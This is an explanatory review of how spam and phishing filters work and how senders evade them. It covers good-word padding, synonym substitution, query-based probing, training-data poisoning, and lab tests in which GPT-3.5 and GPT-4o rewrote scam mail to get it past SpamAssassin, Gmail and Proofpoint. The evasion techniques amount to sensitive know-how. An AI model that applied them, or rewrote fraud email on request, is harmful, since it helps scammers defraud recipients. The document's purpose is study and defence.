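# Machine rewriting of phishing and spam emails: filter evasion and the cost of social engineering

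## How scam email reaches an inbox, and what filters look at

Machine rewriting of scam email means using software to change the wording of an unwanted or fraudulent message while keeping its purpose. Senders do this to get messages past spam filters, the software that sorts incoming mail before anyone reads it, and to convince more of the people who do read them. Until recently, such software did little more than swap words from prepared lists. Language models, programs that learn from large collections of text how to write and rephrase it, can produce a fluent new version every time at very little cost. It is harder to establish whether this has made email fraud more successful or more common, and the answer depends on the kind of scam and on what a mail system checks.

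### Kinds of scam email

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, whether commercial or fraudulent. The sender targets nobody in particular, spends almost nothing on each recipient and relies on the few who respond. For *Spamcraft*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues (2009) infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control) that had become one of the dominant spamming platforms by 2007. Over ten months they saw campaigns aimed at more than 630 million email addresses.

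Phishing is a message that impersonates someone trusted in order to obtain credentials, money or access. Much of it is also bulk mail, in which a scammer imitates a bank or a delivery firm, sends the same text to thousands of people and collects the passwords. Spear phishing is written for one particular recipient, using facts about that person. Some definitions, such as the one in Microsoft's *How Office 365 protects your organization from modern phishing campaigns* (2018), also include messages tailored to a group or an organisation. Under either definition, somebody has to find the facts and write a new message for each target.

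In business email compromise (BEC), a scammer emails someone who can move an organisation's money and poses as a colleague, executive or supplier, usually to redirect a payment. Some scammers imitate an address, while others break into a real account and write from it.

The average reported loss is roughly 100 times larger for BEC than for phishing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, the largest category, with losses of $215.8 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. BEC accounts for 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. These averages are rough because the phishing category includes text messages and phone calls, and because the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so a stolen password that later led to a diverted payment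 may be counted in another category. The difference in losses still explains why some scammers will spend hours on a single recipient, and why faster writing might matter more to them than to a bulk sender, who writes one text and sends a million copies.

### One message through a mail defence

A scammer might pose as a bank and send a phishing email that links to a copy of the bank's login page. Microsoft's description of its mail security product, Defender for Office 365, sets out a typical sequence of checks such an email might go through. Other providers combine similar checks in their own way.

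The earliest checks concern the sender's reputation. The provider keeps records of internet addresses and domains that have sent spam before, and refuses or slows mail from them. Microsoft concedes that attackers now overcome these blocks fairly easily. Botnets are part of the reason. *Botnet Judo* (Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) recounts how blocklists worked so well against the open mail servers spammers once used that spammers moved to botnets, which are networks of thousands of hijacked computers, each with its own address.

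Next comes sender authentication, which tests whether the message really comes from the domain in its From line. Three standards work together:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key published by the domain.
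- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance): the receiver checks that the domain confirmed by SPF or DKIM matches the visible one, and the domain's owner states a preference for handling mail that fails.

That preference can be to deliver the message anyway, mark it as spam or reject it, as SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* explains. DMARC dates from 2015 but joined the internet's formal standards track only in May 2026, with *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). If a scammer forges the bank's own domain and the bank asks for rejection, this check can stop the message. A scammer who registers a similar-looking domain passes, because authentication establishes which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest. Microsoft therefore runs separate checks for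 lookalike names and for senders who impersonate the recipient's usual correspondents.

The provider then compares the link and any attachment with lists of known malicious sites and files, and it may open them in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can do no harm. New malicious sites can be listed quickly. Kreibich and colleagues found that the web domains in Storm's pharmacy spam appeared on one blocklist an average of 18 minutes after their first use, and half were listed before the researchers had seen them in a message.

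The content filter judges the text. Microsoft applies machine-learning models to the header, body and links, and looks at the structure of the body and how often words occur in it. The simplest design, the naive Bayes filter, adds up how much more often each word in a message occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, uses its learned text classifier as only one component of a broader strategy.

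Recipients can still report a scam message that reaches their inbox. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, describes such feedback as key to how Google's filters learn. Microsoft also checks links again when a user clicks them, and removes phishing messages that it recognises only after delivery. Microsoft (2026) calls this removal "an increasingly critical backstop", although the supporting data are its own and concern its own product.

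Rewriting the text of a scam email doesn't change most of what filters check, such as the sending address, the signature, the domain's record, the link's destination and the attachment's contents. It can change the content filter's score and how many recipients become suspicious and report the email. Wording matters more in some scams than in others. A BEC message that asks only for a reply has no link or file to inspect. If it comes from a colleague's hijacked account, it also passes authentication, and the provider has to rely on the text and any unusual account behaviour.

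Recent cases suggest that scammers often get further by sending through a trusted account or service than by improving their writing. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested eleven filters on live mail in May 2026 for the security organisation Virus Bulletin. One of the hardest messages to catch arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used service-desk system, and so passed DKIM for the company that runs it. Another came from a business account that someone had probably hijacked, and it passed all three authentication checks. Its text was short, plain and businesslike, and the harmful link was inside an attached document.

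Such messages were exceptions, as nine of the eleven products stopped at least 99.5% of the phishing in the test. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) puts Gmail's rate above 99.9%, though this is again a company's account of its own service. The test rates describe mass mailings better than targeted fraud. Most of the spam came from Project Honey Pot, which collects mail sent to decoy addresses. The phishing category included only messages with a link to a phishing or malware site, so a fraudulent payment request without a link would not have counted as phishing.

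### The cost of a false positive

A provider could stop nearly every scam by making each check very strict, but it would also block mail that people want. Treating a legitimate message as spam, called a false positive, usually does more damage than letting a spam message through. The recipient can delete spam in a second but may never find a misfiled invoice, since, as Nelson and colleagues observe, the typical user rarely if ever looks in the spam folder. After enough of these errors, people switch the filter off and see all the spam.

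Take an invented office that receives 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages a day, and can run its filter at either of two settings:

| Setting | Spam caught | Legitimate mail misfiled | Spam delivered per day | Legitimate mail lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 0.05% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 10 |

The strict setting keeps nine more spam messages a day out of the staff's inboxes than the lenient one, but it also keeps out nine or ten more messages that they wanted, which most offices would not accept. Răileanu and Luca's scoring also gives false positives more weight than missed spam, subtracting five times the false-positive rate from the catch rate. Excluding newsletters, the lenient setting would score 98.75 and the strict one 94.9, and a product needs at least 98 for certification.

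The lenient rate in the example is based on Google's statement, reported in Van Allen (2015), *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, that Gmail misfiled less than 0.05% of wanted mail, or under one message in two thousand. Microsoft screens 5 billion emails a day, according to its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*. If half of those were legitimate, an error rate of 0.05% would still misfile 1.25 million messages daily.

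In the May 2026 test, nine products misfiled none of the 1,177 legitimate messages, but a sample of this size cannot rule out a true error rate of about one in 400, several times the rate Google gave for Gmail. The open-source filter Rspamd misfiled 39 messages, or 3.31%, which lowered its score by more than sixteen points. Its catch rate was also poor.

Filters must avoid blocking legitimate mail, so they can act on a text only if it looks suspicious enough. Ordinary companies also ask people to review invoices and confirm account details. If a scam is rewritten to read like that mail, a filter cannot block it on its text alone without also blocking some real requests.

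### Templates before language models

Repeated text also makes a scam easier to detect. If a scammer sends the same message to a million people, a provider that recognises one copy, from a user's report or a decoy mailbox, can block every identical copy with hardly any risk to legitimate mail. Bulk senders therefore vary their messages. By the time botnets had taken over large-scale spamming, from about 2004, senders did this with templates, the base texts from which software makes a campaign's many messages. Pitsillidis and colleagues compare a template to a form letter. Some of the text is fixed, and the software fills the gaps differently in each copy, either with random characters or with a word or phrase from a list.

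Storm's operators relied almost exclusively on these lists to vary their emails. Kreibich and colleagues collected 173 different kinds, holding everything from names and web domains to subject lines, and found only one template that used none. Nearly half of the campaigns had a single template. The pharmacy spam ran for 241 days and used almost 70,000 distinct templates, but these differed almost entirely in technical header lines, and the body had only ten versions. A person had to write each new body, and filters evidently did not put enough pressure on the operators to make that worth the time.

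Defenders learned to exploit word substitution because the text around the substituted words never changes and the lists of substitutes are finite. Pitsillidis and colleagues ran captured spam programs in a closed environment and collected the messages they tried to send. Their system found the fragments common to every message, determined whether each stretch in between came from a list or a random generator, and then wrote a matching rule for the whole pattern. It needed only about 1,000 samples, which a single busy machine supplied in under a minute. The rules matched nearly all later spam from the same template and produced no false positives on the legitimate mail in the tests.

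The method depends on a small number of templates and on text that stays the same from copy to copy. A language model can rephrase the entire body of each message, so long fragments don't have to recur and defenders have no finite list of phrases to reconstruct. But rephrasing doesn't change the link. Unless the scammer also keeps changing domains, a million differently worded messages still lead to the same site, and one blocklist entry can catch them all.

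### What the evidence has to answer

Research on machine-written scams measures several different things, and a striking result on one of them can easily pass for a result on another.

Experiments that test rewritten mail against filters usually report an evasion rate, which is the share of previously caught messages that the filter passes after rewriting. When an experiment tests only a content filter, this rate is an upper limit on what rewriting achieves in practice, because a real message would also have to pass checks on its sender and its link.

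To measure whether a scam email persuades its readers, researchers send test messages to volunteers or employees and record the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link. They often deliver these messages without passing them through a filter, so a high click rate doesn't show whether the email would get past one. A click also doesn't mean that the recipient gave up a password or sent money.

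Neither kind of experiment can show whether machine rewriting has changed the amount of fraud, because scammers may have no use for better text, or may be short of something else, such as hijacked accounts to send from or ways to move stolen money. Crime totals can't show this either. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion, but the largest share came from investment fraud. Its costliest form, cryptocurrency investment scams, typically begins with contact through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps rather than email.

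## Why legitimate mail matters: theory and the early filter experiments

In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) identified the only two ways to get past a naive Bayes filter, which scores a message word by word. A sender can add more words that count in the message's favour or use fewer that count against it. Most experiments of the next five years tested the first method, the good-word attack, in which a sender adds words typical of legitimate mail to spam. Rewriting a message can do both at once. The filters in these experiments are about twenty years old and their error rates are out of date, but the way they score words still explains why someone disguising spam would study ordinary mail.

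### The naive Bayes score

The filter learns from messages that people have already labelled as spam or as legitimate mail, which researchers also call ham. For each word it estimates P(word|spam), the probability that a spam message contains the word, and P(word|ham), the same probability for a legitimate message. It then gives each new message a score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + the sum, over the words in the message, of log [P(word|spam) / P(word|ham)]

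The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each word then raises the score if it is more common in spam and lowers it if it is more common in ham. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another. A word typical of ham lowers the score by the same amount regardless of its position or context.

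Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, so that the first term is zero, and blocks any message whose odds of being spam exceed 10 to 1. In natural logarithms, that is a threshold of 2.3. The words and counts here are invented:

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dax | 200 | 10 | 20 | +3.0 |
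| wug | 80 | 20 | 4 | +1.4 |
| fep | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| blick | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | −2.3 |
| snib | 10 | 1 | 10 | +2.3 |

A message containing dax and wug scores 4.4, which means odds of 80 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds blick, the score falls to 2.1, or 8 to 1, and the message passes with its original text unchanged. Adding fep instead would leave the score at 4.4. The sender could also replace dax with fep, which lowers the score to 1.4.

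### What a clean corpus supplies

Blick and snib are equally rare in spam, so a sender who has only spam to study cannot tell them apart. Yet blick gets the message delivered, while snib makes it look ten times more suspicious. The two words differ only in how often they appear in legitimate mail, which the sender can estimate from a clean corpus (a collection of legitimate messages).

Legitimate mail is harder to collect than spam because it is private, while anyone with an email address receives spam. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), write that filter developers had few public collections to train on and could hardly build one that represented every kind of user. Spammers faced the same shortage and had to use other text instead.

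Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how well such stand-ins work. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up a weight for each word, but it sets all the weights together to separate spam from ham as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then took words from four public collections of English and estimated how many a sender would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. They tried both the most common words in each collection and the words much more common there than in spam.

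| Collection | Common words, naive Bayes | Common words, maximum entropy | Common there but rarer in spam, naive Bayes | Common there but rarer in spam, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news, 1987 | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Common words alone were almost useless because they are also common in spam. Comparing the collection with spam, which amounts to estimating both sides of the ratio, reduced the number of words needed in every case, by up to a factor of fourteen. Words drawn at random from a dictionary made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already padding their mail with random words.

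The stand-ins were also unreliable. The Reuters articles gave the best words against the naive Bayes filter and the worst against the maximum entropy filter, while the Usenet discussions did the reverse. All these figures were extrapolated from word weights, not counted from delivered messages, and some exceed the number of words in the list Lowd and Meek used.

Both filters were also trained on the mail of many people. A filter trained on one person's mail should be harder to fool with public text, as Paul Graham argued in 2002. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes his reasoning that the words that count most in a message's favour are the names of the recipient's friends and family and the terms used in the recipient's work, which spammers have no way of knowing. The name of a building project might appear in a third of an engineer's mail, but never in a florist's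 and probably not in a collection of news articles.

Some of this personal vocabulary is public, however. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, looked at uncommon words that appeared online near his own email address. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that about 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. This was one man's informal test, and he had an unusually large public presence. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that the words that worked on Graham-Cumming's filter, including a place name and the name of a hotel chain, would have had no effect on the contributor's own.

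The spam side of the ratio varies much less from person to person, because everyone receives similar spam. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), compared the 100 most frequent words in each month's spam across three archives from 2006. On average, about 80 were also in another month's top 100. A sender can therefore predict fairly well which words to avoid, even for a stranger, but needs the stranger's own mail to know which words would help most. Many filters serve a whole organisation or a large provider, where the combined vocabulary of everyone's mail is closer to general English.

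### Evasion as a game

A sender who knew a filter's weights exactly could calculate the best disguise. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary earns something from every delivered message, but every change to a message costs something, because an advertisement with half its words altered sells less. The adversary measures how far the message's score lies above the threshold, finds the least costly set of changes that closes the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. In the example above, adding the single word "blick" closes the gap.

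The designer of the filter can do the same calculation and work backwards. When a message x′ arrives, the filter considers every spam message x that the adversary would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′|spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x|spam) over every x whose best disguise is x′

If the adversary would have sent x′ unaltered, the sum also includes the probability of x′ itself. The filter uses this total in place of P(x′|spam). A message that barely passes and contains a few strikingly good words now looks suspicious, because many different spam messages could have been changed into that form.

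Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. With no adversary, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and misfiled no legitimate mail. When the adversary instead replaced up to 20 words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. Replacing words was therefore slightly less effective than adding them against the ordinary filter, but harder for the adversary-aware filter to counter.

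These results depend on the very generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the adversary knows every weight in the filter but doesn't expect the filter to adapt. The legitimate mail also came from a single mailing list on a specialised subject, so good words were probably easier to find than in ordinary mail.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides respond to each other for several rounds, with the adversary adding words each time. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. When the adversary had used a set of good words heavily, the filter learned to associate them with spam. The adversary then dropped them, they became typical of legitimate mail again, and the adversary went back to them.

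Real senders cannot see a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, a theoretical companion to their work on good words, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much an adversary has to find out about a filter to evade it. They assumed an adversary who can submit messages to the filter and see only whether it blocks them, starting with one message that it blocks and one that it passes. The adversary wants to get the spam through with as few changes as possible.

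Their answer applies to any linear classifier, which is a filter, such as naive Bayes, that adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. When each feature is a word that is present or absent, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Evading the filter is much easier than reconstructing it, because the adversary doesn't need to solve this problem. Lowd and Meek proved that if every change counts equally, an adversary can always find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of test messages that grows only polynomially with the number of words.

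In simulations on the Hotmail filters, the results were better than the proof guaranteed. The disguised message never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, and in at least half the runs it was within 17% of the minimum. The median number of changed words was 23 against naive Bayes and 10 against the maximum entropy filter. But with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, finding those changes took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting the vocabulary to 1,000 words cut the number of tests roughly tenfold, whether the words were common or chosen at random. These medians exclude the runs in which the simulated adversary never found a starting point (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy).

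### Guessing and querying

Graham-Cumming had presented a similar, small-scale comparison at a conference at MIT in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, POPFile let through 0.04% of the altered copies. He then sent 10,000 copies to a single user, used a remote image in each to track whether it had arrived, and identified a small set of words that got the message delivered. As Graham-Cumming acknowledges, the method was impractical, and it fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

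Wittel and Wu tested only senders who guess which words will get spam past a filter. They took one short message that two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both recognised as spam, and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 variants at each length. SpamBayes, which they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, classifies a message as spam, ham or unsure. With 50 common English words added, it classified 984 of the 1,000 variants as unsure and none as ham. With 100, it classified 943 as ham. Random dictionary words were much less effective, and adding 400 of them got 858 variants classified as ham. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped a little, reducing the number classified as ham with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

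CRM114 caught every variant. Adding common words tended to raise the spam score, and Wittel and Wu suggest that the filter detected suspicious sequences of words, which a filter that scores each word separately would miss. Padding that gets spam past one filter can therefore fail against another or make detection more likely.

Graham-Cumming later summarized this experiment as showing that 50 common words got a message past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as getting past. That depends on the recipient's mail program, because some put "unsure" messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox, according to Nelson and colleagues. A more serious weakness is that the experiment used variants of a single message, with hardly any of the header information that real filters use, so it cannot show how often padding would work on spam in general.

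The Hotmail experiment is better evidence, because it used thousands of real messages and gave both kinds of sender the same filters to beat. Lowd and Meek compared a sender who guesses with one who queries the filter and settles for any good words, and with one who keeps querying to find the strongest:

| Sender | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
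|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Queries, accepts any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Queries, looks for the strongest words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The word counts are again those needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Querying cut the number of words by a factor of about four against naive Bayes and sixteen against maximum entropy. The table makes guessing look more effective than it would be in practice, since it uses the best of the four collections for each filter, and a real sender wouldn't know which was best. With the worst collection, the counts would have been 257 and 735 words.

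Whether the tests are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek think that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By this reasoning, large providers are the most worth probing because their filters cover the most people.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, but it was more vulnerable to senders who could query it. It relied on a number of words with very large weights, and a sender who found those needed few others to get spam through. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to keep its weights smaller, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. Even smaller weights might have made it harder to evade but less accurate on ordinary mail.

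Both filters were set to misclassify 10% of legitimate messages as spam, partly because users had labelled some of their mail wrongly. Almost nobody would accept that rate in practice. At 5% the filters were easier to evade, as expected, because when a provider raises the blocking threshold to reduce false positives, senders don't have to lower a message's spam score as far to get it through.

Karlberger and colleagues studied an attack much closer to modern rewriting, in which software replaced words that had a high spam probability with synonyms that had a lower one. They tried it on 100 spam messages from May 2007, with all headers removed except the subject line. Synonyms alone raised the number of missed messages from 25 to 53 for the open-source filter DSPAM, from 25 to 31 for SpamAssassin, and from 15 to 23 for Gmail.

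SpamAssassin's overall results changed little, although its word-based component became much less effective. In the most aggressive version of the test, which also replaced letters in some words with similar-looking characters, the share of messages that received the component's highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%. But SpamAssassin also checked links, and a single blocklisted address could add more than 10 points when 5 were enough to block a message. DSPAM relied far more on word statistics, so its performance dropped more.

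### How filters can respond

Senders who query a filter need feedback, so Graham-Cumming advises providers to withhold it, for instance by not sending error messages that show which mail the filter rejected. Withholding feedback does not prevent guessing, and it cannot fully stop a sender who opens an account with the provider and sends test messages to that account.

Retraining works against both. In the Hotmail experiment, adding up to 100 words to each message from lists of 1,000 good words found by querying reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% to 87%. The maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on 5,000 more messages, in which the spam was padded in the same way. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack because the overused words no longer counted as good, as in the repeated game of Dalvi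 and colleagues.

The test favoured the defender because the padding came from the same lists before and after retraining. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, also found that retraining helped, but stressed that it works only if later spam contains the same good words as the training spam. The success of retraining therefore depends largely on whether the provider can retrain faster than senders can find new words.

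Retraining also means that the filter learns from text that spammers have written, which they can exploit. Researchers call this contamination or poisoning, and the attacker usually wants the filter to block legitimate mail until its users switch it off. A presentation by SpamAssassin (2004) describes one version, in which the sender fills spam with words from conversational English, users mark the messages as spam, and the filter starts to treat ordinary words as suspicious. Nelson and colleagues found that SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when attack messages of 90,000 words each made up only 1% of the training mail. Unlike disguising a message, this attack requires access to the training data, and such enormous messages are easy to notice. In a small trial, a check that measured each message's effect on the filter before training on it caught all the attack messages.

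The research behind the SpamAssassin presentation also produced a proposed defence against spam disguised with legitimate words. As Graham-Cumming recounts, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added common English words to spam and saw the filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fall from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They proposed that filters should ignore common words, or push a word's spam probability towards a neutral 0.5 if an outsider could easily guess that the recipient uses it. Under the second proposal, only words that are hard to guess would count strongly in a message's favour, so a sender would gain much less from public text and more from the recipient's own mail. The proposal suits personal filters best, because a filter that serves millions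 of people has less personal vocabulary to use.

Jorgensen and colleagues used another approach, multiple-instance learning. Their filter split each message into parts, classified each part separately, and blocked the message if any part looked like spam, so good words in one part could not compensate for bad words in another. The most successful version grouped words by whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral, regardless of their position in the message.

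They tested it on 36,674 messages in chronological order, training on one batch and testing on the next, and added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch. The words came from a list based on the whole collection, so the simulated sender had a better clean corpus than most real ones would. With precision fixed at 90%, the share of spam that each filter caught changed as follows:

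| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Multiple-instance, split at the middle of the message | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Multiple-instance, split by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam carried extra words, so a catch rate of 50% is consistent with nearly every padded message escaping. The padding worked even though only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used.

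Padding barely reduced the performance of the multiple-instance filter that sorted words by type, even though its training data contained no padded messages. But when the simulated sender knew exactly which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message, the filter caught only 74% of the spam, and nearly a quarter of the messages it blocked were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter in that test defeated for practical purposes.

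They also trained a logistic regression filter only on words typical of spam, so that it ignored good words. Padding had no effect on it, but it caught at most 72% of spam. A filter needs evidence of legitimacy to tell a real invoice from a fake one that uses similar words, but senders can try to imitate any evidence it accepts.

Multiple-instance learning also assumes that the incriminating words are still in the message. This is true when a sender adds a block of unrelated text to an unchanged advertisement. But if the sender replaces those words, as in the synonym experiments, the filter may have no suspicious part left to find.

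### What language models change

A language model learns the patterns of ordinary prose from far more text than any of the collections in these experiments contained. Someone who uses one to rewrite a scam may therefore have little need for a separate clean corpus, because the model roughly replaces the legitimate side of the ratio. This is an inference, since none of the early experiments tested such a model.

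The main support for it is Lowd and Meek's finding that a sender could use public text in place of private mail. A sender who had never seen a Hotmail user's inbox could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 112 to 149 words from old news articles or Usenet discussions. Both early groups also expected text generation to improve such attacks. Lowd and Meek noted that a sender could hide a list of good words by using a language model to turn it into sentences, and Wittel and Wu suggested generating or transforming whole messages with a vocabulary of good words.

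The synonym experiment supports the same conclusion. Karlberger and colleagues needed a thesaurus, a program to identify parts of speech and another to guess which sense of a word the sender meant, since "car" might otherwise have become "cabin". They also trained a filter on about 12,000 legitimate messages to find which words to replace. A language model can choose words that fit the sentence without any of these tools, although it has no direct information about how a particular filter would score them.

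The inference is weaker for filters that learn from one person's mail. Fluent general English resembles the common words that did poorly on their own in Lowd and Meek's test, so any advantage over them would have to come from leaving out spam vocabulary. A model can include the names of a recipient's colleagues or current projects only if the sender provides them. Real correspondence is still a valuable source of these details, and a scammer who has broken into a business mailbox already has it. Direct tests are needed to show how far fluent rewriting alone lowers the scores of newer filters, many of which do more than count words.

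## Laboratory tests of language-model rewriting against filters

In most direct tests of rewriting, researchers take spam or phishing from a public collection, check which messages a filter catches, have a language model reword those messages and run the filter again. With the same filter and language model, the evasion rate can be 9% or 74%, depending on how much of the original message the researchers keep.

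### SpamAssassin with and without headers

Both figures come from Josten and Weis (2024), *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword spam from SpamAssassin's public collection, then about 20 years old, and ran the SpamAssassin filter on its default settings. They prepared two versions of the collection. One kept the original headers, the technical lines that record a message's origin and route, except that the addresses were anonymised and the date was current. The other kept only the date, subject and address lines, so the filter had little besides the text to judge.

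| | Original headers | Most headers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the filter | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Passed before any rewriting | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91.0%) |
| Caught before any rewriting | 1,457 | 189 |
| Passed after word substitution | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |
| Passed after rewriting by the model | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The results in the right-hand column are impressive as a test of text alone. Rewording whole passages got nearly three-quarters of the messages past the filter, while replacing suspicious words with milder ones from a prepared list got none through. But the filter had already passed 1,902 of the 2,091 messages with their headers removed before any rewriting, so a sender who could actually remove the headers would have little need for a language model.

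The gap between the columns comes from how SpamAssassin scores messages. The filter adds up points from many rules and blocks a message if the total reaches 5. Suppose a message gets 3 points for its headers and 4 for its text. If rewording cuts the text score to 1, the total falls to 4 and the message passes. If the headers alone score 6, no change to the body can get the message through. Removing the headers cut the filter's catch rate from 62% to 9%, a far larger effect than rewording had while the headers were in place.

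Rewriting got 107 more messages past the filter in the version with headers and 101 more in the version without, or between 4% and 5% of all the messages sent in each case. The evasion rates, 9.4% with headers and 73.7% without, differ so much because they count only messages that the filter had caught before, and the model rewrote about eight times as many of those in the version with headers. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the stripped spam got through in the end, but 1,902 of those 2,003 messages had passed before the model rewrote any. The jump in the evasion rate is better evidence that headers matter than that rewording the body does, though Josten and Weis read it as a sign that rewording matters a great deal.

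The evasion rates also leave out messages that the model refused to rewrite, 262 with headers and 44 without. If those count as failures, the rates fall to about 8% with headers and 56% without. GPT-4o, a newer model, refused nearly 95% of the same requests. Both models are now old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often current models would refuse.

Josten and Weis excluded every message that the filter had initially passed, so they could not see whether rewriting would have made some of those look more suspicious. They also sent no legitimate mail through the filter, so the false-positive rate at these settings is unknown.

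SpamAssassin's Bayesian component, which uses word statistics, has to learn from labelled mail. Josten and Weis don't describe training it, so the filter's fixed rules may have produced most of the scores. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about Bayesian filters than the paper's title suggests.

The age of the mail could have biased the results either way. Web addresses from twenty-year-old spam have probably dropped off the blocklists, which could have helped messages get through, since a single listed link was enough to block a message in the synonym experiments of Karlberger and colleagues. But the version with full headers combined a current date with routing records from decades earlier, and a filter may treat that mismatch as a sign of forgery. Josten and Weis write that they cannot tell how much the results are due to their method and how much to the old collection and the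 choice of filter.

### Commercial filters

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) took 600 phishing messages from the public Nazario collection, mostly deceptive requests with fake links, and 400 from a public collection of "Nigerian" frauds, which typically promise the recipient a large sum of money. GPT-4o rewrote the subject and body of each message twice, with more guidance the second time. The researchers tested two commercial products, Gmail's spam filter and Proofpoint, which is sold mainly to organisations. They also tested SpamAssassin and three simple classifiers that they had trained on other messages from the same collections.

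The table shows the share of phishing emails each filter missed, calculated from the published counts. The paper's recall figures differ slightly because its formula appears to mix counts of phishing and legitimate emails.

| Filter | Nazario, original | Nazario, less guidance | Nazario, more guidance | Nigerian fraud, original | Nigerian fraud, less guidance | Nigerian fraud, more guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
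| Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 0.3% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% | 1.0% | 10.8% | 15.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 5.5% | 13.7% | 30.3% | 3.0% | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| Support vector machine | 7.5% | 11.2% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 20.5% |
| Logistic regression | 5.2% | 14.2% | 23.3% | 1.8% | 16.3% | 18.3% |

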